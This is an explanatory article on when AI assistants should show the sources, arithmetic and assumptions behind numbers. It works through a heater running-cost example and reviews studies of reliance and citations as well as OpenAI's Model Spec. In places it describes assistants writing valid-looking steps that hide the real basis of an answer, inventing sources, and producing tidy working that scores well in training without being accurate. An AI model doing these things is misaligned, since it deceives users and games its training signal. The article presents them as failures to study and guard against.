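# When an AI assistant should show its sources and arithmetic without being asked

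## What lies behind a number an assistant gives

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often include numbers in their answers, like prices, doses, distances and growth rates. An assistant may have found a number on a web page, retained it from training, calculated it from other numbers or guessed it, but the sentence it writes can look the same in each case. People who build assistants therefore have to decide how much an assistant should show about where its numbers come from, including when the user has not asked.

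Consider a user who is thinking of buying a small electric heater. The user passes on the power rating from the label and asks what the heater would cost to run over the winter. The assistant answers "about $184". Behind that answer is this calculation:

1.5 kW × 6 hours a day × 120 days = 1,080 kWh

1,080 kWh × $0.17 per kWh = $183.60

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast an appliance draws energy. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on an electricity bill, is what a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour. The assistant used the standard method, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Estimating Appliance and Home Electronic Energy Use* gives for householders: multiply power by hours of use, then by days, then by the price of electricity. The user supplied the 1.5 kW and the assistant looked up the $0.17, but it assumed the six hours and the 120 days.

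The $183.60 and the 1,080 kWh are *derived figures*, which the assistant calculated from other numbers rather than copied from a source. The *provenance* of an input is where it came from: the user, a retrieved document, a tool, the model's memory or a guess. *Working* means the inputs, their sources, the steps and the assumptions that the assistant shows to support a figure. The reply "about $184" contains no working.

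A *decisive assumption* is one that would change the user's decision if it changed within a plausible range. Suppose the user will buy the heater only if it costs less than $250 a winter to run. If the season lasts 150 days instead of 120, the cost rises to $229.50, which is still under the limit. But if the heater runs nine hours a day instead of six, the cost rises to $275.40 and the user won't buy it, so the assumption about hours is decisive. Neither change would matter to a user willing to spend $500. Whether an assumption is decisive therefore depends on the decision, and the user who asked about the heater didn't mention one.

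### Four kinds of figure and how they go wrong

A copied figure is one the assistant takes from something in front of it, such as the user's message, a web page or a file. The assistant usually copies the digits correctly and more often makes mistakes about what the number measures. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models answer questions from US company filings, many of them on topics where such mistakes are easy to make. GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of a games company. The 256 in the filing is the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report and presented it as the figure for the end of the financial year.

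The price of electricity is easy to get wrong in similar ways. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the official averages, and its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives the August 2026 figure as 18.16 cents per kWh for homes and 14.87 cents across all customers, including factories. Only the residential figure suits a living-room heater. EIA does not collect prices directly, so it calculates both figures by dividing revenue by the amount of electricity sold. The assistant's $0.17 may be out of date, since ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026* cites an EIA estimate of 17.29 cents for the average home in 2025. Official pages also go out of date, and the worked examples on the U.S. Department of Energy page use 11 cents.

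A remembered figure is one that the model reproduces from its training without consulting a document. If the assistant had written $0.17 from memory instead of searching, the reply would have read the same. Training stops at some date, so remembered prices, populations and office-holders go out of date. Remembered figures also come without a source, and if the model adds one, that source may not exist or may not contain the figure.

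A number can be wrong even when the assistant names its source and has the document available. In a case from the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model working from a company's annual report gave the 2025 revenue as $2,949 million. The correct figure in the report is $2,977 million, and the model's figure appears nowhere in the relevant part. Nobody could tell from the answer whether the model had misread the number, misremembered it or made it up.

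The obvious risk with a calculated figure is a slip in arithmetic. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, found that errors clustered in rounding and computation, while invented facts and refusals together were close to absent. Such slips can be hard to notice. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) studied AI agents that write research papers from data and found that about 4% of the numbers in a sample of the agents' additions were wrong. The errors were small and plausible. One agent rounded −3.05% to −3.0%. Another reported a change of 48 episodes out of 200 as "48 points" instead of 24 percentage points.

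A wrong input is just as easy to miss when the arithmetic is correct. In another task from the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a model had to divide a company's operating cash flow of $945 million by one category of revenue, $1.76 billion. It divided instead by a similarly named category of $16 billion, so the ratio came out about nine times too small.

An estimated figure is one the assistant picks because no source supplies it, such as the six hours a day and the 120 days. No record can show these estimates to be false, but they may still be far from the user's habits. The assistant's typical mistake is to leave them unstated, so the user never learns that it made a choice. Copied figures can also involve assumptions. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that the wattage on a label is the maximum an appliance draws, so using it in the heater calculation means assuming that the heater runs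 at full power for all six hours, which a heater with a thermostat may not do. An assistant that uses a national average price also assumes that the user pays about that much, but ConsumerAffairs gives a 2026 forecast of about 30 cents for New England.

The same faults, put into the heater calculation one at a time, give these answers:

| Fault | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stale input | The price is 11 cents, from an old worked example | $118.80 |
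| Wrong definition | The price is 14.87 cents, the average for all customers | $160.60 |
| Wrong unit | The assistant treats 1.5 kW as 1.5 kWh a day | $30.60 |
| Slip in arithmetic | The assistant loses a 10 when multiplying 1,080 by 0.17 | $173.60 |
| Unstated assumption | The thermostat in fact keeps the heater off half the time | $183.60, where $91.80 is right |
| Unstated assumption | The user in fact lives in New England and pays 30.01 cents | $183.60, where $324.11 is right |
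| Invented source | The assistant credits the $0.17 to a report that does not contain it | $183.60 |

With an invented source the answer may even be correct, and only the working is false.

### How a model arrives at a number

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model adds each token to the text before producing the next, until the answer is complete. During training, a computer adjusts the model's very large set of internal numbers until the model continues human text well. The model has no copy of that text to consult when it answers. Its "memory" of a price is a tendency to produce certain digits after certain words, and the same process produces both well-established figures and made-up ones.

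If the model writes "$184" straight after the question, any multiplication took place inside the network, where there is no text to read. It can also write out the steps first, and the tokens that follow can then build on them.

Current assistants do much of this writing out of the user's sight. Before answering, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks the results and drops the approaches that fail. This is *hidden reasoning*, text that a model writes before its answer and that the user sees only in summary or not at all. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, software developers never receive the raw text. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models only if they request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. One reason for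 withholding it, given in OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), is that the text may contain material that breaks those rules, and another is competition.

In the heater case, the model might have compared four hours with eight and settled on six without the user seeing any of this. If the reply does include working, the model writes it separately for the reader after the reasoning is over, and it may not match that reasoning.

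Models can also call *tools*, which are separate programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding application runs the program and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. For the heater, the model might send the search engine a query about US household electricity prices and get back a page with the figure 17.29 cents. It might then send the interpreter the line 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17, get back 183.6, and write "about $184".

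Unlike hidden reasoning, a tool call lets the application keep an exact record of what was sent and what came back, whatever the model writes later. The interpreter also multiplies reliably, but it can't correct a wrong input, such as eight hours instead of six. The model still chooses the inputs and writes the result into the reply.

### Valid steps and faithful steps

When an assistant shows its full calculation, a reader might want to know whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful. Steps are *valid* if they lead correctly from the stated inputs to the stated answer, whether or not the model used them. Anyone with a calculator can check that. Steps are *faithful* if they match the process by which the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness for chain-of-thought, the research term for steps that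 a model writes on the way to an answer. By this definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the factors that causally affected the output and correctly describes how they led to it. It need not list every operation inside the network.

The steps in a reply can be valid without being faithful. Suppose the user had added that a neighbour's heater cost about $184 last winter. The model settles on $184 because of that remark, then finds hours and days that produce it, such as six hours a day for 120 days. The reply shows the same calculation as before and doesn't mention the neighbour. The arithmetic is correct, but the steps are not faithful because the model chose the inputs to fit the neighbour's bill. Had the neighbour paid $245, the reply could have shown eight hours a day, and the arithmetic would still have been correct. A user who wanted an independent check on the neighbour's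 figure would not have got one, because the reply only repeats that figure.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this pattern as a shortcut from the user's prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps, and experiments with planted answers have shown real models doing this. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for such failures, likewise treat reasoning as potentially unfaithful even when every step is factually correct. Steps can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model multiplies 1,080 by 0.17, wrongly gets $173.60 and shows exactly that calculation.

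A record of tool calls shows only part of how the assistant reached its number. If the log shows that the interpreter received those four numbers and returned 183.6, the multiplication took place as displayed, but the log does not show why the model sent six hours.

### Three practical problems

The user who asked about the heater did not ask for the calculation. Showing it anyway is *volunteering*, and an assistant needs some way to decide when to do it. A New England household that runs the heater nine hours a day cannot tell from "about $184" alone that the figure is far too low for it. But a reply that set out the source, steps and rounding behind every number would bury the answer, and plenty of numbers need no support. Showing the calculation also affects how much people trust a figure. It may help them avoid *overreliance*, which means acting on a wrong answer, but it may also produce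 *false reassurance*, a rise in confidence that comes from seeing a calculation, regardless of its quality.

Companies train assistants partly by scoring answers and adjusting the model towards the ones that score well. If scorers favour answers that show steps, training may produce a model that adds steps everywhere, or one that produces tidy calculations and official-looking sources that score well but don't make the figures more accurate.

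Testing the result is difficult for a related reason. An evaluator has to check whether the assistant volunteers its working only when it should, which requires some prior agreement on when that is. The evaluator also has to check whether the displayed steps produced the answer. A calculator can confirm that 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 makes 183.60, but it can't show whether the six hours came from a judgement about how people use heaters or from the neighbour's bill.

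## What readers do when they are shown sources and steps

If the assistant had shown how it calculated the $184, the user could have noticed that six hours a day was too low, or that the electricity price was out of date. Since 2024, researchers have studied whether people do notice such things by giving them right and wrong answers from AI systems, with or without supporting material, and recording how much they trusted or accepted the answers. Most of these experiments use factual questions, but some ask people to check calculations, tables or spreadsheets.

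Researchers call it *reliance* when a person adopts the system's answer. Reliance is useful when the answer is right and is called overreliance when it is wrong. An experiment has to measure the two separately, because supporting material that raises both may only have made people more trusting, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

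Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with a think-aloud study. In June 2024, 16 participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one maths problem. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in nine. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources, they changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19.

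One of the maths problems was to find how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked sources and corrected the mistake. Checking only the doubling would not have revealed it.

Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. They also grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, and they trusted answers more when the explanations were fuller. Nine of the 16 took these explanations to be, at least in part, an account of how ChatGPT had reached its answer, some of them because its maths answers were laid out step by step.

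Kim and colleagues then tested explanations, sources and contradictions on a larger scale. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each reply was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time, and they did not learn the correct answers as they went. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publishing their design and analysis plan before collecting data, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

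| What Theta showed | Accepted Theta's answer when it was right | Accepted Theta's answer when it was wrong | Answered correctly when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

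When Theta was right, a participant who accepted its answer was also right, so the first column shows accuracy as well as reliance. People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about five. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, so they helped people tell the two apart. When Theta showed both, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared. Participants who saw a wrong answer with an explanation and sources were correct about as often as those who saw the wrong answer alone, but they were clearly more confident.

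This doesn't mean that assistants should drop explanations. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. They would end up with the correct answer about 65% of the time when shown only the answer, 71% with sources, 75% with an explanation and 77% with both. Sources alone would beat the combination only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. These figures are rough, since people who use an assistant every day learn how reliable it is. They also count every error equally, while a rule for when to show working unasked has to treat a wrong dose as worse than a wrong fact about Brazil.

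Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it did not). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do this. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make the share just under half. The Brazil reply is the closest the experiment came to a derived figure, because a reader could divide one number by the other. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so part of the difference may come from the three questions in which they occurred.

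Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and people clicked in about 26% of the cases where Theta offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. Those who didn't click answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because more careful people clicked.

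### Citations that few people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) studied trust instead of reliance. In March 2024, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own through a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals, and the citations were either valid or random. The researchers got the valid citations by sending the finished answer to Google and attaching the top results, so these were not pages that GPT-4 had used. They took the random ones from the web addresses for other participants' questions.

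Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation's numeral, which displayed the page's address. Some of these movements may have been accidental, and they don't show that anyone opened or read the page. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one, but a mouse is also more likely to cross one of five numerals by accident. People probably verified well below a tenth of the answers against a source.

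Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors. This gap is hard to explain. People could tell that a citation was off topic only from its address, which they looked at for fewer than one answer in ten. Ding and colleagues also found no drop in people's later ratings after they looked at a random citation. Chance may have produced much of the gap, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

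The evidence that random citations raise trust more than no citations is weaker still. In the summary of their paper, Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their regression puts valid citations 0.39 points above no citations, which implies that random ones were about 0.13 above, but they do not test that smaller difference. Their only direct test covers answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. People checked too few answers for the test to show that the two are equal, either.

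People who checked the sources also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues expected this because they start from a theory in which trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But the experiment does not show that checking lowers trust. People who already doubt an answer have a reason to check its source, an odd address may create that doubt, and a poor answer may lead people both to check and to give a low rating. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly assign who checked.

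*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a clearer result on bad citations. Its 4,927 participants, a sample representative of US adults, saw answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to mark where the model was more or less certain. This lowered trust, even when the colours marked high certainty as well as low. Neither experiment measured whether people ended up with correct beliefs, and neither set out to study calculations.

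### Checking calculations, tables and spreadsheets

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 university students to check worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One layout was ordinary text. The other three let the student move through the steps with buttons and gave each quantity its own colour. One of these showed the steps as highlighted text, one as lines resembling computer code and one as a diagram.

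Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive layouts. However, nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The more useful measure is how often students found the faulty step, which is hard to guess. They found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. Zhou and colleagues also report faster checking in their abstract, but the differences in time between the layouts were not statistically significant. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which looks like a copying error. The experiment therefore needs to be repeated, with a larger share of correct solutions.

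All of these students saw steps, so the experiment can't show whether steps are better than none. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with competition-level maths in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Nineteen students who had passed an entry test judged answers without a calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the problem and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the working helped.

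The same experiment suggests a reason. AI models that had to judge the bare answers without reasoning first were right 55.0% of the time. They were right 84.8% of the time when they were shown the working, and 85.0% when they saw only the answers but could reason first. Steps may therefore help most when a reader could not have worked out the answer alone, and these students mostly could.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, verifying facts taken from a document. They gave 162 people tables that an AI model had filled in from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

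| Supporting material | Entries accepted | Judgments correct | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds |

An ideal reader would have accepted 70%. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly on the wrong entries. The averages in the table imply that people caught roughly 74% of the wrong entries with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the AI explanation. The gap was widest for entries that combined several pieces of information, such as a study's main finding.

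The explanations in this experiment were unusually likely to mislead. The same model that had filled in the table wrote them, and the researchers had instructed it to justify whatever the entry contained. But they told participants that a different AI would check each answer, so people had good reason to mistake a defence of the answer for an independent check. An assistant that writes out its working after settling on a number may create the same impression.

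*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, a Microsoft Excel assistant that pauses after each step, explains what it has done and shows the formula and cells involved. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With Pista, people could explain more of what the assistant had done, and they rated it as more helpful. But they completed only slightly more of the required parts of the task (53%, against 50% with the other version). Only six of the 16 used the formula display. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

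In the first experiment of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people also rated a chatbot's statements about data as more accurate when the statements linked to the analysis behind them. All ten statements were correct, so the rise in trust was deserved, but the experiment doesn't show that such links help people catch errors.

The experiments differ in the age of their models and in how much they have to do with numbers:

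| Experiment | Models | Role of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2024 | Only where participants happened to ask about them |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, mid-2024 | A few answers depended on populations or percentages |
| Li and Aral | Google's AI Overviews | No calculations to check |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | School arithmetic |
| Zhu and colleagues | Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Grok-4 | Competition maths in the test with students |
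| Irons and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | Some table entries contained figures |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Spreadsheet formulas |

None of these experiments used one of today's strongest models. This matters less where researchers supplied the errors, because those results depend on how people read, not on how often a model fails. But a better model's errors may be harder to see. Using AI models as judges, Zhu and colleagues found that wrong answers from more accurate models were harder to catch than those from weaker ones. None of the experiments gave people an everyday estimate, like the cost of running the heater, where some assumptions are about the reader's own life.

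### Why working can reassure without helping

One explanation for false reassurance is that people skip the working, take its presence as a sign of care and accept the answer. The low rates of clicking and hovering fit this, as does the finding that invented links raise trust as much as real ones. The task times in the Theta experiment are weaker evidence. A paragraph of explanation added only two to ten seconds to the average task, which suggests skimming, but people who saw no explanation more often spent time writing a follow-up question, so the difference may understate how long people spent reading.

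If people skip the working because checking is tedious, designers should make checking easier. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that overreliance falls when an explanation makes an answer easy to verify, and that people accept the answer when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. This fits the table experiment, in which people shown the three paragraphs instead of the full article took about 13 seconds less per judgment and caught at least as many errors. A designer can also force people to think before they accept an answer. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding systems, with which they performed worse. Showing less working may also be better in some cases, since people can be reassured by working they haven't read.

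The other explanation is that people read the working but cannot judge it. Even when Irons and colleagues left out cases in which participants had not opened the supporting material, people with AI explanations missed more than half of the wrong entries. In *TableTalk* (2025), a study of an AI agent that helps people build spreadsheets, one participant responded to a broken formula by repeatedly describing to the agent what the formula should do, without inspecting it. A link to the analysis has the same limit. If the code was meant to cover people aged 45 to 70 but omits the age filter, only a reader who can follow the code will notice. Kim and colleagues say that readers without the time or knowledge to judge an explanation rely on how fluent it is, and AI models write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

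These readers need something to compare the working with, so a shorter route to the source is not enough. In tests with AI judges, Zhu and colleagues found that neither rewriting an explanation in a clearer style nor adding words about the model's confidence helped the judges catch errors. Comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed did help in maths, and adding the results of an outside fact-check helped with factual questions. The students who found more faulty steps when the layout improved could already do the arithmetic and mainly had trouble following it in a block of text, which is not a problem for an AI judge.

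Both explanations can be true of the same reply. A user who skims the line 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 may miss the six. Someone reading it closely can confirm the multiplication, which is the part least likely to be wrong, but can't judge the $0.17 without an electricity bill. That user can judge the six hours without a source, provided the assistant states plainly that it assumed them.

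## Deciding whether to volunteer the working

An assistant has to decide what to mention before it knows what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI gave its models explicit guidance on this kind of choice in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec. It has revised the document several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026, so the 2025 provisions are a worked-out answer to the problem but may no longer be in force.

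### OpenAI's guidance of October 2025

OpenAI told the model to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. On a natural reading, "would" covers the user with a $250 limit, who would reconsider the hours after learning that they were a guess. "Should" covers a user who would ignore the warning, although a careful person in the same position would check first. Neither condition holds for a user willing to spend $500.

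This test is about doubt, which an assistant can express without showing any working. "Roughly $184, but this is uncertain" gives the user nothing to check. The line 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 shows the working but not which number is uncertain. "About $184 if you run it six hours a day" gives the user a number to check and shows that it is the uncertain one.

One example in the 2025 text concerned the number of piano tuners, and OpenAI classed a reply that gave only an estimate as a violation. The question is a standard estimation exercise associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. Anyone can estimate how many piano tuners work in a city by guessing the number of households, the share that own a piano, how often owners have it tuned and how many pianos a tuner can service in a year. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell which of those guesses to replace. The heater reply has the same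 weakness, though it looks less like a guess because the power rating and the electricity price are precise.

However, OpenAI advised the model to summarise rather than include every detail, and to offer an "audit trail", a fuller record of the steps, to users who asked for one. It also limited the length of replies, so a model could not meet the standard by attaching a full derivation to every number.

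A different rule applied when developers fed a model's output straight into an application. OpenAI noted that such output typically has to follow a precise format, so adding a helpful sentence about assumptions could make it unusable.

Much of the document consisted of defaults, which users and developers could override. OpenAI wrote them down to make the model's behavior predictable. A request for code, for instance, doesn't make clear whether the person wants an explanation or just something that runs, and a request for a number doesn't make clear whether they want the working or just the answer. A model that decided this anew each time would be harder to rely on.

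### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a revision of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The revision also removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", which did not work through a problem before answering. Writing out the steps in a reply could improve those older models' answers, but when a model's reasoning is hidden, the steps in its reply are there only for the reader.

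OpenAI replaced the August text on 29 October. The new version has five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both values are reasons to tell a user about a decisive assumption. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer.

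The provision closest to volunteering the working is in a new part of the document about context, such as earlier conversations, stored memories and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask the user when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the recipient's bank details have changed. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If the assistant uses the New England electricity price because the heater user once mentioned an apartment in Boston, it should mention that inference, since the user may have moved.

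Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes another passage, in which OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or consequences they had overlooked, as well as what the user seems to want at the moment. This resembles the 2025 test for expressing uncertainty, although OpenAI's examples concern choices that people may regret, such as sending an angry email.

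The accounts by Newsroom America, Constantin and KIberblick do not mention the 2025 test, the piano tuners or the audit trail, so anyone citing those provisions as OpenAI's current rules should first check the new text. Mowshowitz worked from a comparison of the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the general approach to uncertainty probably survives. The advice on length is more likely to be gone, since length is a matter of style.

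Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and how models behave.

### Weighing the benefit against the cost

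For a case without an obvious answer, it helps to set out what showing the working could gain and lose. The following rule is a simplified sketch devised for this purpose, and it does not come from a published source. Showing working pays when

pL(r₀ − r₁) + (1 − p)G(a₁ − a₀) > c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the figure is wrong | 0.1 |
| L | Loss from using a wrong figure | $1,000 |
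| G | Gain from using a right figure | $100 |
| r₀ | Chance that the user relies on a wrong figure without working | 0.8 |
| r₁ | Chance that the user relies on a wrong figure with working | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| a₀ | Chance that the user relies on a right figure without working | 0.8 |
| a₁ | Chance that the user relies on a right figure with working | 0.85 |
| c | Cost of reading the working | $2 |

The rule comes from comparing the user's average net gain with and without the working. Without it, the user gains (1 − p)Ga₀ from right figures and loses pLr₀ to wrong ones. With it, r₁ and a₁ replace r₀ and a₀, and the user also loses c. Subtracting one average from the other gives the inequality.

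Suppose the working helps the user notice errors, so reliance on wrong figures falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The benefit is then 0.1 × $1,000 × 0.2 + 0.9 × $100 × 0.05 = $20 + $4.50 = $24.50. This is far more than the $2 cost, so the assistant should show the working.

If the working only makes the figure look more careful, and reliance on wrong figures rises to 0.9, the first term becomes −10 and the total is −$5.50. The working then does harm even before the cost of reading it. With these numbers, the break-even value of r₁ is 0.825, so the working is worth showing only if it raises reliance on wrong figures by less than 2.5 percentage points.

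The acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured for factual questions can replace the invented ones. With the same p, L, G and c, showing sources alone would have a benefit of about $15.60 and showing an explanation alone about $5.30, so either would be worthwhile. Explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers, so they would stop being worthwhile once the loss from a wrong figure passed about $1,700. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, so their benefit would grow with the loss.

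The burden of reading is easy to overestimate. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, $2 pays for six minutes. A line of working takes a few seconds to read, so time alone is seldom a good reason to leave one out. Crowding is a more serious problem. If a reply comparing three heaters under four electricity tariffs shows a calculation for each of its 12 figures, the user may skip the one assumption that matters, and the value of c has to include that risk.

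The rule treats a figure as either right or wrong, although an estimate that is 5% too low may be harmless while one that is 50% too low may do a lot of harm. It counts only the user's gains and losses, but a wrong figure in a report can mislead many other people. It also leaves out the possibility that the assistant could find a better number.

### Questions to ask in order

An assistant does not have values for r₁ or L during a conversation, but it can still follow the reasoning behind the rule by answering some questions until one settles whether to show its working.

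1. Has the user or developer already decided? A request for "just the number" or a fixed output format normally determines what goes into the reply. According to KIberblick, explicit instructions in the current Model Spec always outrank preferences that the model has inferred from context at the same level or below.
2. Can the assistant remove the doubt? It may be able to look up a current price, run the calculation in a code interpreter or ask the user a short question. A better figure is worth more than a careful account of a poor one.
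3. Would a plausible error change what the user does, or cause harm if the user acted on it? If not, the figure can stand alone.
4. Could the figure be wrong by that much? The assistant should judge this from where each input came from and how many steps lie between the inputs and the answer. If an error could cause serious harm, a small chance is enough.
5. Can this user do anything with the working? If so, the assistant should show the part that the user can check. If not, it should give a range, or name the document or person that can settle the matter.
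6. How much fits? The assistant should put the most important input next to the figure and offer the rest.

In the heater example, the assistant can look up the electricity price, so it should do that first. For a user with the $250 limit, the decision depends on the hours of use, which only the user knows. The assistant should therefore state its six-hour assumption in the reply, or ask about the hours first if it expects the user won't mind a short delay.

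### Six cases

If a runner asks for 26.2 miles in kilometres, the assistant should answer only "42.16 km", because a mile is exactly 1.609344 km and the runner has nothing to decide. A conversion needs a little more working when a unit has two meanings. A car that travels 40 miles on a US gallon uses 5.9 litres per 100 km, but one that travels 40 miles on a British gallon uses 7.1. If the assistant can't tell which gallon the user means, it only needs to add "for US gallons" to its answer.

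A loan comparison is harder because correct arithmetic can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a user wants to borrow $20,000 and asks which is cheaper, 6% interest over five years or 7% over four. If the user repays on schedule, the 6% loan costs $3,199 in interest and the 7% loan costs $2,988. The 7% loan is $211 cheaper despite its higher rate because the user repays it sooner.

That answer assumes that the user keeps the loan to the end and pays no fee. If the user paid off either loan in full after two years, the interest would come to about $1,990 at 6% and $2,191 at 7%, so the 6% loan would be cheaper. A $300 fee on the 7% loan would also make the 6% loan cheaper. The user can judge both assumptions without knowing the formula for monthly payments, so the assistant should say that the 7% loan is cheaper if the user keeps it for the full four years and pays no fee. It should also give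 the monthly payments, $387 at 6% and $479 at 7%, since a user who can't afford the higher payment can only take the 6% loan. It can leave out the formula unless the user asks for it.

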